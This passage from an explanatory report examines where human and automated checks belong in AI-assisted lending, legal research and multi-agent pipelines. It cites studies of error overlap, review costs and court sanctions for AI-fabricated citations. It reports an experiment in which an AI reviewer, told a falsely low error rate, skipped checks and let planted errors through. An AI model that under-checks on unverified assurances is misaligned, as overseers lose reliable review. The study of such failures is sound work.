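Suppose software checks the loan summaries first and finds 80% of the errors. If the reviewer then finds 60% of the rest, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the original errors remain, compared with 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% if the reviewer finds only 30%. The *d* in the rule must therefore be the conditional detection rate, the share of errors the reviewer finds among those that earlier checks missed.

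This rate can be much lower than the reviewer's ordinary detection rate. If a reviewer working alone would find 60 of 100 errors, and the software catches 80, including 54 of those 60, the reviewer would find only six of the remaining 20, or 30%. A trial in which the reviewer works without the software would give 60% and make the combined process look safer than it is.

The software also lowers *p*, the error rate in the loan summaries, from 5% to 1% once someone has fixed the errors it finds. Review then prevents $120 of losses per summary if the reviewer finds 60% of the remaining errors, and $60 if the reviewer finds 30%. Both are less than the cost of review, about $170. With the software in place, review is worth its cost only if an escaped error costs more than about $28,000 when the reviewer finds 60% of errors, or $57,000 when the reviewer finds 30%.

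Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, show how much checks can overlap in the errors they find. They built a chain of four AI agents that turned company filings into a financial report, planted 346 wrong figures after the first agent's work, and ran the same software check at each of the three handoffs. The checks found 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, 10.6% of the errors would have got past all three, but 23.1% did. The second and third checks found only 6% of the errors that the first had missed. A human reviewer would probably overlap less with the software than a second copy of the same check does, but the only way to know is to count the errors the reviewer finds that the software missed.

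### Where to check when work has several steps

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets a ten-step task right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). At 90% per step, that falls to about 35%. These figures assume that steps fail independently, that any mistake spoils the result, and that later steps don't repair earlier mistakes.

Checking every step is expensive. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates the cost when a perfect check follows each step and the agent repeats any step that fails. For *n* steps with an error rate of *e* and checks that cost *v* times as much as a step, the expected cost is *n*(1 + *v*)/(1 − *e*) times the cost of one step. With ten steps, a 2% error rate and checks that cost half as much as a step, the total rises from the cost of 10 steps to that of about 15. A human check may cost far more than the step itself, so most firms will have to choose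 a few steps to check.

One good place for human review is just before an action that nobody can undo. Correcting the account number while a payment is still a draft might cost $100. Once a bank has sent $20 million to the wrong account, it might recover all but $1 million. Even if only 0.5% of payments contain such an error and the reviewer finds 60% of them, a check before sending that costs about $170 prevents an average loss of $3,000 per payment.

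Another good place for human review is early in the work, if later steps will build on the result. In Singh and Pawar's chain, one agent extracted figures from the filings, a second calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote the text, and a fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings. In their example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent uses this figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the third writes about "significant cost headwinds", and the fourth approves the analysis as sound. When GPT-4o looked for suspicious figures without access to the filings, it found 72.0% of the planted errors right after extraction but only 50.9% in the final report.

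Without any check, 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report. A check at the end reduced this to 58.4%, and checks at every handoff reduced it to 16.2%. The comparison puts the final check at a disadvantage because it could only flag errors, with no later agent to fix them, whereas a human reviewer could send the report back. The fall in GPT-4o's detection rate is better evidence for checking early, although the rate may have fallen partly because later agents left some wrong figures out of the text.

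Early checks can also save the reviewer time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise AI agents. When the final result was wrong, most people read through the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers then built a model that adds up the time these stages take and places checks to minimize the expected total.

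Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The checks chosen by the model cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229. They saved about 29% of the time for early mistakes and about 2% for mistakes in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. These results cover only time, and the tasks had low stakes. For actions with serious consequences, the researchers suggest studying mandatory checks that apply however accurate the agent seems.

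The early steps that matter most aren't always obvious. *Sherlock* (2025), which describes a system for placing automated checks in agents' work, plants faults in individual steps and measures how much each one damages the final output. A bank could do the same before deciding which steps its reviewers should check.

### Choosing which items to review

A firm also has to decide how many items a person should read at a given step. Suppose the bank has 1,000 loan summaries, 20 of them wrong, and errors are equally common in large and small loans. A reviewer who finds 60% of the errors would do as follows:

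| Method | Summaries read | Errors among them | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 20 | 12 |
| Review above a risk threshold (the largest loans) | 200 | 4 | 2.4, but the costliest |
| Review when the system is unsure | 200 | 12 if its confidence is a good guide, 4 if it is useless | 7.2 or 2.4 |
| Random sampling | 200 | 4 | 2.4 |

Full review finds the most errors, but reviewers may not be able to keep up. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team with a queue of work to check. The average wait is proportional to *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor rises from 4 at 80% of capacity to 19 at 95%. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others in the queue, so as the queue grows, the best response in the model is to check only the riskier drafts and to spend less time on those. Overloaded reviewers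 may skim drafts that the firm believes are getting a full review.

Errors that escape review can also create more work for the same team. In the model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand. For example, a task might take 60 minutes by hand and 20 minutes to review, with each escaped error taking five hours to repair. AI would then help if errors escaped in 10% of tasks (20 + 30 = 50 minutes) but not if they escaped in 15% (20 + 45 = 65 minutes). Bartolucci and Vivo derived this result mathematically and did not observe real reviewers.

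A risk threshold directs reviewers to the items where an error would do the most harm. The letter in The Business Times suggests that a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement, while assembling documents may not. But errors below the threshold can add up. A hundred errors of $9,000 each cost more than one of $500,000. Anyone who knows the limit can also split a payment to stay under it. The threshold also has to reflect how people will use the item. Lonkar points out that a date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it determines a filing deadline.

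Reviewing only the items the system is unsure about works best with two cut-offs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that, when a firm can combine a cheap check with an expensive one, an optimal policy is to accept items with high scores, reject those with low scores and send the rest to the expensive check. Suppose a perfectly reliable human review costs $150, accepting a wrong summary costs $20,000 and rejecting a correct one costs $1,000. Review is then worth its cost for any summary whose probability of being correct is between 15% and 99.25%.

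It is hard to get a confidence score that reflects how likely a system is to be right, and Qwen's confidence in the restaurant experiment did not. Lonkar adds that the score has to apply to the decision people will make. A system may assign high confidence to every digit in an amount and still be wrong about whether the amount is a debit or a credit.

Random sampling lets most errors through, but it can reveal unexpected kinds of error and show what the other selective methods miss. It is sensible to review the largest and least certain items and a random sample of the rest.

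### *Counting the Bandages*: the cost of trusting a system too much

The cost rule requires an estimate of how often the system is wrong, but reviewers may overestimate its reliability. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested what happens when they do, in an experiment with AI models as reviewers and no human participants. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors but then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

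Lijo mainly argues that a claim about time saved is incomplete without a count of the errors that escaped. He proposes reporting a break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra escaped errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only when an escaped error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, consultants using GPT-4 on a deliberately difficult task took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60.0% of them were right, compared with 84.5% of those without it. The break-even defect cost there is about 47 minutes, and Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade.

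He also recalculates two well-known results. In OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. If an expert reviews every output, even instant AI drafts can't make the work more than 3.7 times faster. In a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, using AI slowed programmers by 19% or 24%, depending on how the data are averaged.

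A mathematical model in the paper describes how long someone should spend checking a draft. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if it's missed. Checking saves time on average when more than 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a worker who knows the true error rate checks just long enough to bring the rate of missed errors down to 0.85%. A more accurate AI system therefore speeds up the work but doesn't improve the finished product until the system's error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops. Making errors easier to find does improve the finished product. This exact result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors.

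In the experiment, AI models drafted short briefs with nine figures from three companies' filings. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures would save time overall if more than 27 / 600 = 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

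When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything in 96% of cases. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked all nine figures. It switched close to the break-even rate, so it was following the costs in its instructions fairly well.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. In 29 of the 40 reviews, it looked up nothing. Wrong figures got past it in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The false error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to an average of 135 minutes of later losses. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing, and errors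 got through in 17.5% of the briefs. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, so errors got through only when it hadn't looked up those lines.

The study is small, with 540 sessions and one reviewer model. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis before the main run but did not file them with an outside registry. He is an independent researcher who works on an AI product, and he discloses that Claude helped to write the paper and run the experiment. People don't usually have the costs of an error written out for them, so they may respond quite differently to a reassuring error rate. Firms that use one AI model to check another have a more direct reason to keep untested accuracy claims out of the reviewer's instructions.

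### When can a firm stop reviewing?

If a system's true error rate is *q*, the probability that *n* independent audits all find nothing wrong is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/*n*. After 100 clean audits, the error rate is probably below 3%, and after 300 it is probably below 1%. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 clean items to show a rate below 0.1%.

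The bank would need about 210 clean audits before it stopped reviewing the loan summaries, where review breaks even at an error rate of 1.4%. In Lijo's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 140 briefs with no errors of its own, which bounds its error rate below 2.1%. At a break-even rate of 4.5%, about 67 clean audits would have been enough to stop the review. In a comparison on 20 of the briefs, having Haiku draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet do the work alone, and the reviewer corrected nothing.

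The 3/*n* bound is too low if the audits aren't independent or the auditors miss errors. Lonkar warns that pages from one bank statement or invoices from one supplier are not independent. Lijo's 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so he calls his own count generous. If the auditors find only 60% of errors, the bank needs about 350 clean audits instead of 210. Finding a single error also raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

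A clean record also applies only to the system and the kind of work the auditors examined. McKinsey says agents in use often need adjusting every couple of days as models, other software and business needs change. Any adjustment that could affect the output weakens the evidence from earlier audits.

For the most serious actions, a firm may never collect enough clean audits to drop human review. If an undetected payment error costs $1 million on average, and the other numbers stay the same, review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.03%. The bank would need more than 10,000 clean audits, all on the same version of the agent, before it could justify sending payments without a person's approval.

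## Where do checkpoints belong in AI-assisted legal research?

When work has several steps, human review is often most useful early, before later steps build on a mistake, and just before an action that is hard to undo. In legal research, that means checking the question at the start and the brief before filing it. Courts require lawyers to check the brief but mostly leave the earlier checks to the firm, although a reviewer who sees only the finished brief can't find every earlier error.

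The table follows the invented case of the New York shop owner who sent a lease renewal notice three weeks late. No court or regulator prescribes this whole sequence, but much of it is based on what went wrong in real cases.

| Stage | Who is competent to check | What that person opens | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The lawyer responsible for the client | The lease, the letters and the notes of the client interview | The question in writing, with the facts it assumes |
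| Choosing jurisdiction and sources | A lawyer who practises in the court that will decide | The court's place in the hierarchy and the database's coverage list | Courts, dates and databases searched |
| Retrieving authorities | A lawyer or law librarian | The results of a separate search, including decisions against the client | Searches run, and cases rejected with reasons |
| Reading | A lawyer | Each opinion and its later history | The point, page and weaknesses of each case |
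| Drafting | The lawyer who read the cases | The draft beside the reading notes | Versions showing which text AI wrote or changed |
| Cite-checking | Someone who did not write the draft, with a lawyer to judge support | Every source cited in the final version | Who opened each source, and what they changed |
| Signing | The lawyer whose name is on the brief | The cite-check record and the authorities | The signature, and when the signer received the draft |
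| Answering challenges | A senior lawyer from outside the team | Every authority in the filing, and related filings | The corrections and the letter to the court |

### Before the search

The shop owner's lawyer asked an AI research tool whether a court can excuse the delay. Suppose the lease also requires the landlord to send a reminder before the deadline, and the landlord never sent one. The owner's notice may then not count as late, and the lawyer should have asked how a missing reminder affects the deadline. A brief based on the tool's answer could cite ten real decisions, quote them correctly and describe them fairly, but still leave out the owner's best argument.

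A final read-through is unlikely to catch this, because the reviewer compares the brief with the decisions it cites, and they match. Only someone who goes back to the lease would notice the problem, and by then the research, the reading and the draft all address the wrong question. Correcting the question before the search would have taken a few minutes, but if the brief is due the next morning, there may be no time to start again.

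Hogan Lovells notes that a broad request for "the law on X" is much more prone to error than one that specifies the source material, the jurisdiction, the facts and the form of the answer. Writing these down also gives the responsible lawyer something short to approve.

Someone who knows which decisions bind the court needs to check the choice of jurisdiction. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, an immigration case before the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, about half of the cases cited in one brief either did not exist or were falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions. Ancel Glink's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the court sanctioned the lawyer.

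A lawyer in a New York trademark dispute made a similar mistake. In a February 2026 opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that he had cited a non-existent decision of a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to support a point about a New York business law. After a co-defendant's lawyer alerted the court, the lawyer who wrote the brief offered a real Washington case with a similar name, but it concerned credit reporting and didn't mention the New York law. Failla wrote that any reasonable lawyer should have hesitated to cite a federal case from Washington on New York state law, even before reading it. The case he had meant to cite came from New York's highest court, and he had cited it correctly earlier in the lawsuit.

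The same lawyer had given up a legal database subscription because of its cost, and he told another lawyer in the case that he could not verify some of his citations. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library but said he didn't have time. Before research starts, a firm should therefore make sure that its reviewers can open the sources the tool cites.

### Finding and reading the decisions

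The tool's list may omit the decision that matters most, and citation-checking software won't detect the omission. A lawyer or law librarian has to search again, preferably without seeing the list. It helps to search for decisions that favored the landlord, where New York courts refused to excuse a late notice. If the searcher records which cases they rejected and why, a partner can question those choices later.

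Some lawyers have cited adverse decisions without noticing. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing people before it because of observations she drafted with AI. According to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026), she cited non-existent cases, paragraphs falsely attributed to real judgments, and real judgments that were irrelevant or plainly contradicted her argument. She admitted that she had not sufficiently checked the case law. The court called this an "understatement" and concluded that she had not checked some of the references at all.

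US courts have made reading an explicit duty. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. Instead of reading a case, the lawyer in *Flycatcher* sometimes looked for a second case that cited it. Judge Failla accepted this as a useful addition to research but not as a substitute for reading the case, because it shows only what another court thought the case said.

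A paralegal can confirm that a decision exists and that the quoted words are on the page. Deciding whether a ruling about rent supports a claim about late notices takes legal training, and usually requires reading the facts and the court's reasoning as well as the cited page. In *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), a Delaware company-law case, a brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who run an organisation almost always have a financial stake in its success. A database search would have confirmed only that *Perconti* exists, but Vice Chancellor Lori Will pointed out that it is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain this idea.

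### Drafting and cite-checking

A brief can go wrong even after someone has read the cases carefully. The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the partner who signed the *Leiske* brief used an AI tool to draft and condense arguments. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was testing the tool, which the firm had not approved for general use. He then left the cite-check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. When AI rewrites a sentence that relies on a citation, someone who has read the case should check the new wording. Saved versions of the draft show which sentences have changed since the last check.

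Copying from an old brief carries the same risk. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided by the Seventh Circuit in March 2026, a lawyer cited two non-existent cases and a false quotation. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) explains that she denied using AI and said she had pasted the material from another brief, which remains untraceable. The errors were in the section on the standard of review (how closely an appeal court examines the earlier decision), which lawyers often reuse. The court found the denial by the lawyer, a former chief federal immigration judge, "plausible", as Bott reports in *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (2026). A firm that checks only text it knows to be AI-generated would have missed these errors.

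The cite-check should therefore cover the final version, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The checker opens each source and confirms that it exists, that the court and date are right, that any quoted words are on the cited page, that the decision supports the sentence that cites it, and that it is still good law. At ten minutes per case, checking a brief that cites 60 cases would take ten hours, which may explain why lawyers look for shortcuts.

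A second review doesn't help much if it misses the same things as the first. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with more than 900 lawyers, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports about 42 inaccuracies, including misquotations of the US Bankruptcy Code. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reports that the firm's correction list included wrong page references, misdescribed holdings and authorities that appeared to be invented.

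The firm told the judge that its staff had not followed its AI policies and that a secondary review had also missed the AI-generated citations, as Reuters reported in Insurance Journal. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. The firm also wrote, in a letter quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, that the review missed other errors that seemed to come at least partly from manual work. The reviewers' unfamiliarity with AI therefore doesn't fully explain what they missed. It's unclear whether they opened the cited sources or mainly read the motion for its argument. The 42 inaccuracies are only the ones that got through, so they don't show how many errors the review caught.

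The lawyer in *Flycatcher* had no person check his citations. By his own account, he ran some of the arguments through vLex, a legal research platform with AI features, put the brief through a cite-checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". Fourteen of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. He suggested that the automated checks had introduced errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases. The National Law Review (2026) notes that, in her view, he would have broken the rules even if his story were true, because he submitted cases without reading them.

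Two days after the brief was filed, the lawyer for another defendant sent its author a list of the faulty citations. He later told the court of at least 13 non-existent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the quotations attributed to them.

### Why it is not enough that the cases exist

Checking only whether the cited cases exist would catch just one of the five errors planted in the earlier lease paragraph. A firm may be tempted to stop there because software can look up a citation in seconds.

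The partner in *Leiske* argued that his cases were real and that his broader points were arguably consistent with general legal principles. The court rejected this defence in November 2026. According to The Legal 500, the court noted that AI tools also invent quotations and cite real decisions for claims those decisions never addressed. The lawyer who signs must make sure that someone has reviewed the authorities and that each one supports the point it is cited for.

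A judge deciding on a punishment may use a narrower definition of error than a reviewer should. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York case, Judge Gabriel Gorenstein fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes his decision, which did not count a citation as fabricated if the case was real and on the right topic, even if the lawyer had completely mischaracterised its holding. He still called such citations "grossly misleading". A cite-check that used his definition of "fabricated" would miss them.

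Canadian figures suggest that checking whether cited cases exist would still help a lot. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that by 4 November 2026 the database Courtready had recorded 284 Canadian decisions that mention problematic use of AI, 230 of which involved non-existent cases. Looking up the citations should have flagged most of these 230 filings, though not necessarily every error in them. It would probably not have flagged the other 54, almost a fifth of the total. The true share of problems that a lookup would miss is probably higher, since a misdescribed case is harder to notice than a missing one.

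### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature is the last checkpoint before filing. A lawyer who presents a brief certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. An invented decision doesn't count as existing law, and *Park v. Kim* requires lawyers to at least read the authorities they rely on.

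The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, applied existing professional duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Lawyers must review AI output before submitting it to a court, which includes checking citations and correcting errors of law and fact (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, *Verify, Guide, Train*, 2026).

The *Leiske* court accepted that lawyers routinely and properly rely on junior lawyers and paralegals for cite-checking. But the duty stays with the person who signs, so the partner had to pay a $2,500 fine himself. In practice, a signer needs evidence that someone competent has opened every source, and would be wise to read the decisions the argument depends on.

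Delaware's version of Rule 11 also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, except in exceptional circumstances. The firm in *Leiske* avoided sanctions because it had banned unapproved AI tools in 2023, had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output since July 2025, and had trained more than 200 employees. These measures did not keep the errors out of the brief.

Some courts also require a separate certification. In January 2026, Florida's Eleventh Judicial Circuit, a state trial court, ordered parties to include an AI certification on any pleading, motion or other court record, according to Robinson and colleagues. UNC Law Library describes a Florida rule that requires filings to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Delaware judges have ordered certifications in individual cases after finding false citations, as the Court of Chancery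 did in *An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025).

The Manhattan bankruptcy court reminds lawyers to "review and verify any computer-generated content" but doesn't require them to disclose AI use, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Sullivan & Cromwell filed the Prince Global motion in this court, so the warning was already in place when the firm's reviews failed.

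A certification doesn't show that anyone checked the filing. The lawyer in *Jimenez-Fogarty* swore that she manually compares case names and citations with legal databases. Gorenstein found this obviously false for the briefs in question, because such a check would have immediately exposed each fabricated citation. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, a Pennsylvania case, a lawyer argued that the judge's order on AI did not clearly require "human verification only". The judge replied that Rule 11 already required the lawyer to verify his filings, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026).

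English law reaches a similar result by a different route. In *Ayinde* (2025), the Divisional Court, part of the High Court, warned that lawyers who put false legal material before a court may be referred to their regulator, ordered to pay the costs they wasted, or prosecuted for contempt of court. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands these duties. A 2026 tribunal decision makes the qualified lawyer in charge of a matter responsible for having documents checked. The firm's lack of an official AI tool is no excuse, since anyone with access to Google has access to AI.

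The current judicial guidance, issued in October 2025, still cautions against using AI for legal research. Hogan Lovells points out that practice is changing quickly and that judges now use secure AI systems for tasks such as transcription and checking draft judgments for inconsistencies. In May 2026, the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, issued guidance that calls for verification and appropriate records. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has consulted on new rules for AI in court documents, but its proposals focus on witness statements and expert evidence.

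### Lawyers who sign late or without looking

In many US courts, an out-of-state lawyer must work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practice in that court. This requirement should add a checkpoint, but it adds little if local counsel signs the filing without reading the cited authorities.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case from June 2026, out-of-state lawyers on both sides drafted briefs that cited non-existent cases, and neither side's local counsel caught them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026) describes how the plaintiff's local counsel discussed the substance of drafts with the main lawyer but never checked the citations and didn't know he had used AI. The judge found her careless rather than dishonest, but still sanctioned her. The city's local counsel did not know that his side was filing the motions with his signature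 on them.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026. Keckley's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026) reports that the judge found three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

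A court may excuse a lawyer from a fine because the draft arrived late, but the false authorities have still reached the court. Local counsel can agree on a deadline for receiving the draft that leaves time to open the sources before filing, and can ask the court for more time if the draft is late. The judge in *Bunce* said she would readily have granted an extension to the lawyer who claimed he had to rush.

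The signature can also become meaningless. In a New York case involving the company LiveVideo, a lawyer let other people use his electronic filing credentials to submit papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that one brief still contained a sentence beginning "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". Almost anyone who read the brief before it was filed would have noticed that sentence.

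### Answering a challenge after filing

Once someone reports a false citation in a brief, the other authorities it cites are suspect too. A senior lawyer who did not work on the brief should look up all of them again, then check related filings. Sullivan & Cromwell re-reviewed all its filings in the Prince Global case and sent the judge a list of corrections.

Other lawyers have fixed only the errors the other side pointed out, or only some of them. The partner in *Leiske* filed a corrected brief one day after the other side reported the errors. He removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He then complained that the other side should have discussed the problem with him before telling the court. Will replied that false citations leave the parties nothing to negotiate. Robinson and colleagues recount that in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a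 large law firm responded to a court's concerns with a revised brief that still contained half a dozen AI errors. The firm did not mention AI.

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* asked the co-defendant's lawyer, who had found his earlier errors, to check his new draft. He then submitted two more documents with false citations. In February 2026, Judge Failla entered default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a ruling on its arguments.

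A good record can show which checkpoint failed. Before ruling on sanctions in *Leiske*, Will ordered the partner to explain who had entered the prompts and how the output got into the brief. He also had to describe the instructions to the paralegal, the databases used for checking, whether any lawyer had verified the cited text, and whether the paralegal's corrections had made it into the final version. Firms could use her list to decide what to record as they work, which is much easier than reconstructing it six months later.

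Opposing lawyers often find errors, but nobody should count on them to do so. In *Dec*, they missed the non-existent cases and the false quotation. The Seventh Circuit did not sanction them, but it wrote that this "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", a remark that EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) highlights. Another court, quoted in the ABA Journal, said that lawyers must do at least a basic cite-check of the other side's cases.

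Courts may also make the offending lawyer pay for this work. In October 2026 Failla ordered the lawyer in *Flycatcher* to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported his errors. The National Law Review notes that she cut the fees by 10%, largely because the offending lawyer worked alone and had limited means. She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report faulty citations as these become more common. But an opponent has little reason to look for errors that don't affect the result. In *Dec*, for example, the false citations supported a legal standard that neither side disputed.

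Lawyers also cannot rely on the judge to notice fabricated citations. Dechert describes an Oklahoma judge who used ChatGPT for research and drafted an order that cited two non-existent cases.

### Why the case database shows no failure rate

Damien Charlotin's database of court matters listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The database had listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, so it grew by about five cases a day.

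The failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many documents people have prepared with AI. The 1,492 failures would be a rate of about 1.5% if Americans had filed 100,000 such documents, or about 0.015% if they had filed ten million. Both rates would include only the failures that someone noticed and a court discussed in more than a passing reference.

The database also leaves out errors that checkpoints caught. If a cite-checker at a law firm removes an invented case before filing, no court hears about it. The database therefore can't show what share of errors cite-checks catch, or whether firms with a second reviewer do better than those without one. The rising count may reflect more use of AI, more careful judges and opponents, or worse checking.

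Many of the people in such databases had no lawyer. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), Matthew Lee provisionally classifies 64% of his 100 entries as people representing themselves, including lawyers acting for themselves and companies without a lawyer. Another 18% involve lawyers or law firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Droit-inc reports that people representing themselves account for 83% of the Canadian decisions examined. These figures don't show that lawyers make fewer mistakes per filing, because the number of AI-assisted filings by each group is unknown. Lee warns against using his figures to compare groups, and his list includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones.

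A real failure rate would require a random sample of filings and someone to open every source they cite.

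## Where do checkpoints belong in AI-assisted financial work?

A court brief can be filed with one lawyer's signature, but banks have long had different people analyze a loan, approve it and pay it out. An AI agent can do parts of several of these jobs, so a bank has to decide which jobs to keep separate.

The table tracks the manufacturer's request for $20 million to replace an older loan. The bank limits debt, including leases, to 4.5 times EBITDA.

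| Stage | What software should check | What a person should check | What the person must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Every figure, against the filing | The few figures that decide the loan | The page of the filing, with its unit, period and company name |
| Calculation | Every result, by recalculating it | The formula, when someone writes or changes it | The formula and the bank's definition of each term |
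| Assumptions | Whether each one has a source | Whether each one is reasonable | The source, past results and the effect of a bad year |
| Recommendation | Whether the loan breaks a lending limit | Whether the memo omits a reason to refuse | The memo, the filings and the bank's own records on the company |
| Approval | Whether the approvers have authority for the amount | Whether to lend | The ratio, exceptions to policy and disagreements among analysts |
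| Execution | Amount, currency and recipient, against the approved loan | Whether this payment should leave the bank | The total leaving the bank, the receiving account and the approval |
| Reconciliation | Every payment, against the ledger and the loan record | Every difference that software can't explain | Both records and the payment's history |

### From the filings to the committee's decision

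A credit memo may contain 300 figures, but only three determine whether the manufacturer meets the limit: $240 million of borrowings, $60 million of leases and $60 million of EBITDA. Software can compare all 300 with the filings. For those three, a credit analyst should open the complete filings rather than extracts the agent selected, and read the column headings as well as the numbers.

People add little by redoing the arithmetic. It makes more sense for a credit officer to approve the formula once, including the rule that leases count as debt, and for the bank to lock it so that the agent can fill in the inputs but not change the formula. Someone has to review the formula again when the lending policy or the accounting rules change.

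A person needs to judge the agent's assumptions every time. Suppose the agent correctly reports a ratio of 5.0 but recommends an exception because it expects EBITDA to grow by 20% next year. That growth would bring the ratio down to 300 / 72 = 4.2. To reach 4.5, EBITDA would need to grow by only 11%, to 300 / 4.5 = $66.7 million. The memo should include the 11% figure so that a credit officer can compare it with the company's order book and past growth. It should also show a bad year, such as one in which the manufacturer loses the customer that buys 40% of its output. If EBITDA fell by 40% to $36 million, the ratio would be 8.3, but EBITDA could fall further because the factory's fixed costs would remain.

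The agent can draft the recommendation, but a credit officer should sign it, preferably one whose pay doesn't depend on making the loan. The officer has to look outside the memo for reasons to refuse, such as late payments in the bank's records or a colleague's note that the large customer is talking to a competitor.

The committee refuses the loan at a ratio of 5.0. If the owners then invest $40 million and the company uses it to repay debt, the ratio falls to 260 / 60 = 4.3 and the committee approves the loan. The committee should record the amount, the recipient and any conditions in a form the payment software can read, because later checks compare the payment with this record.

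### Maker-checker

Under maker-checker, one person (the maker) prepares a transaction and another (the checker) must approve it. Banks use it to guard against both fraud and mistakes, since a dishonest employee needs an accomplice to send a payment. Payment software usually enforces the rule by rejecting an approval from the login that entered the transaction.

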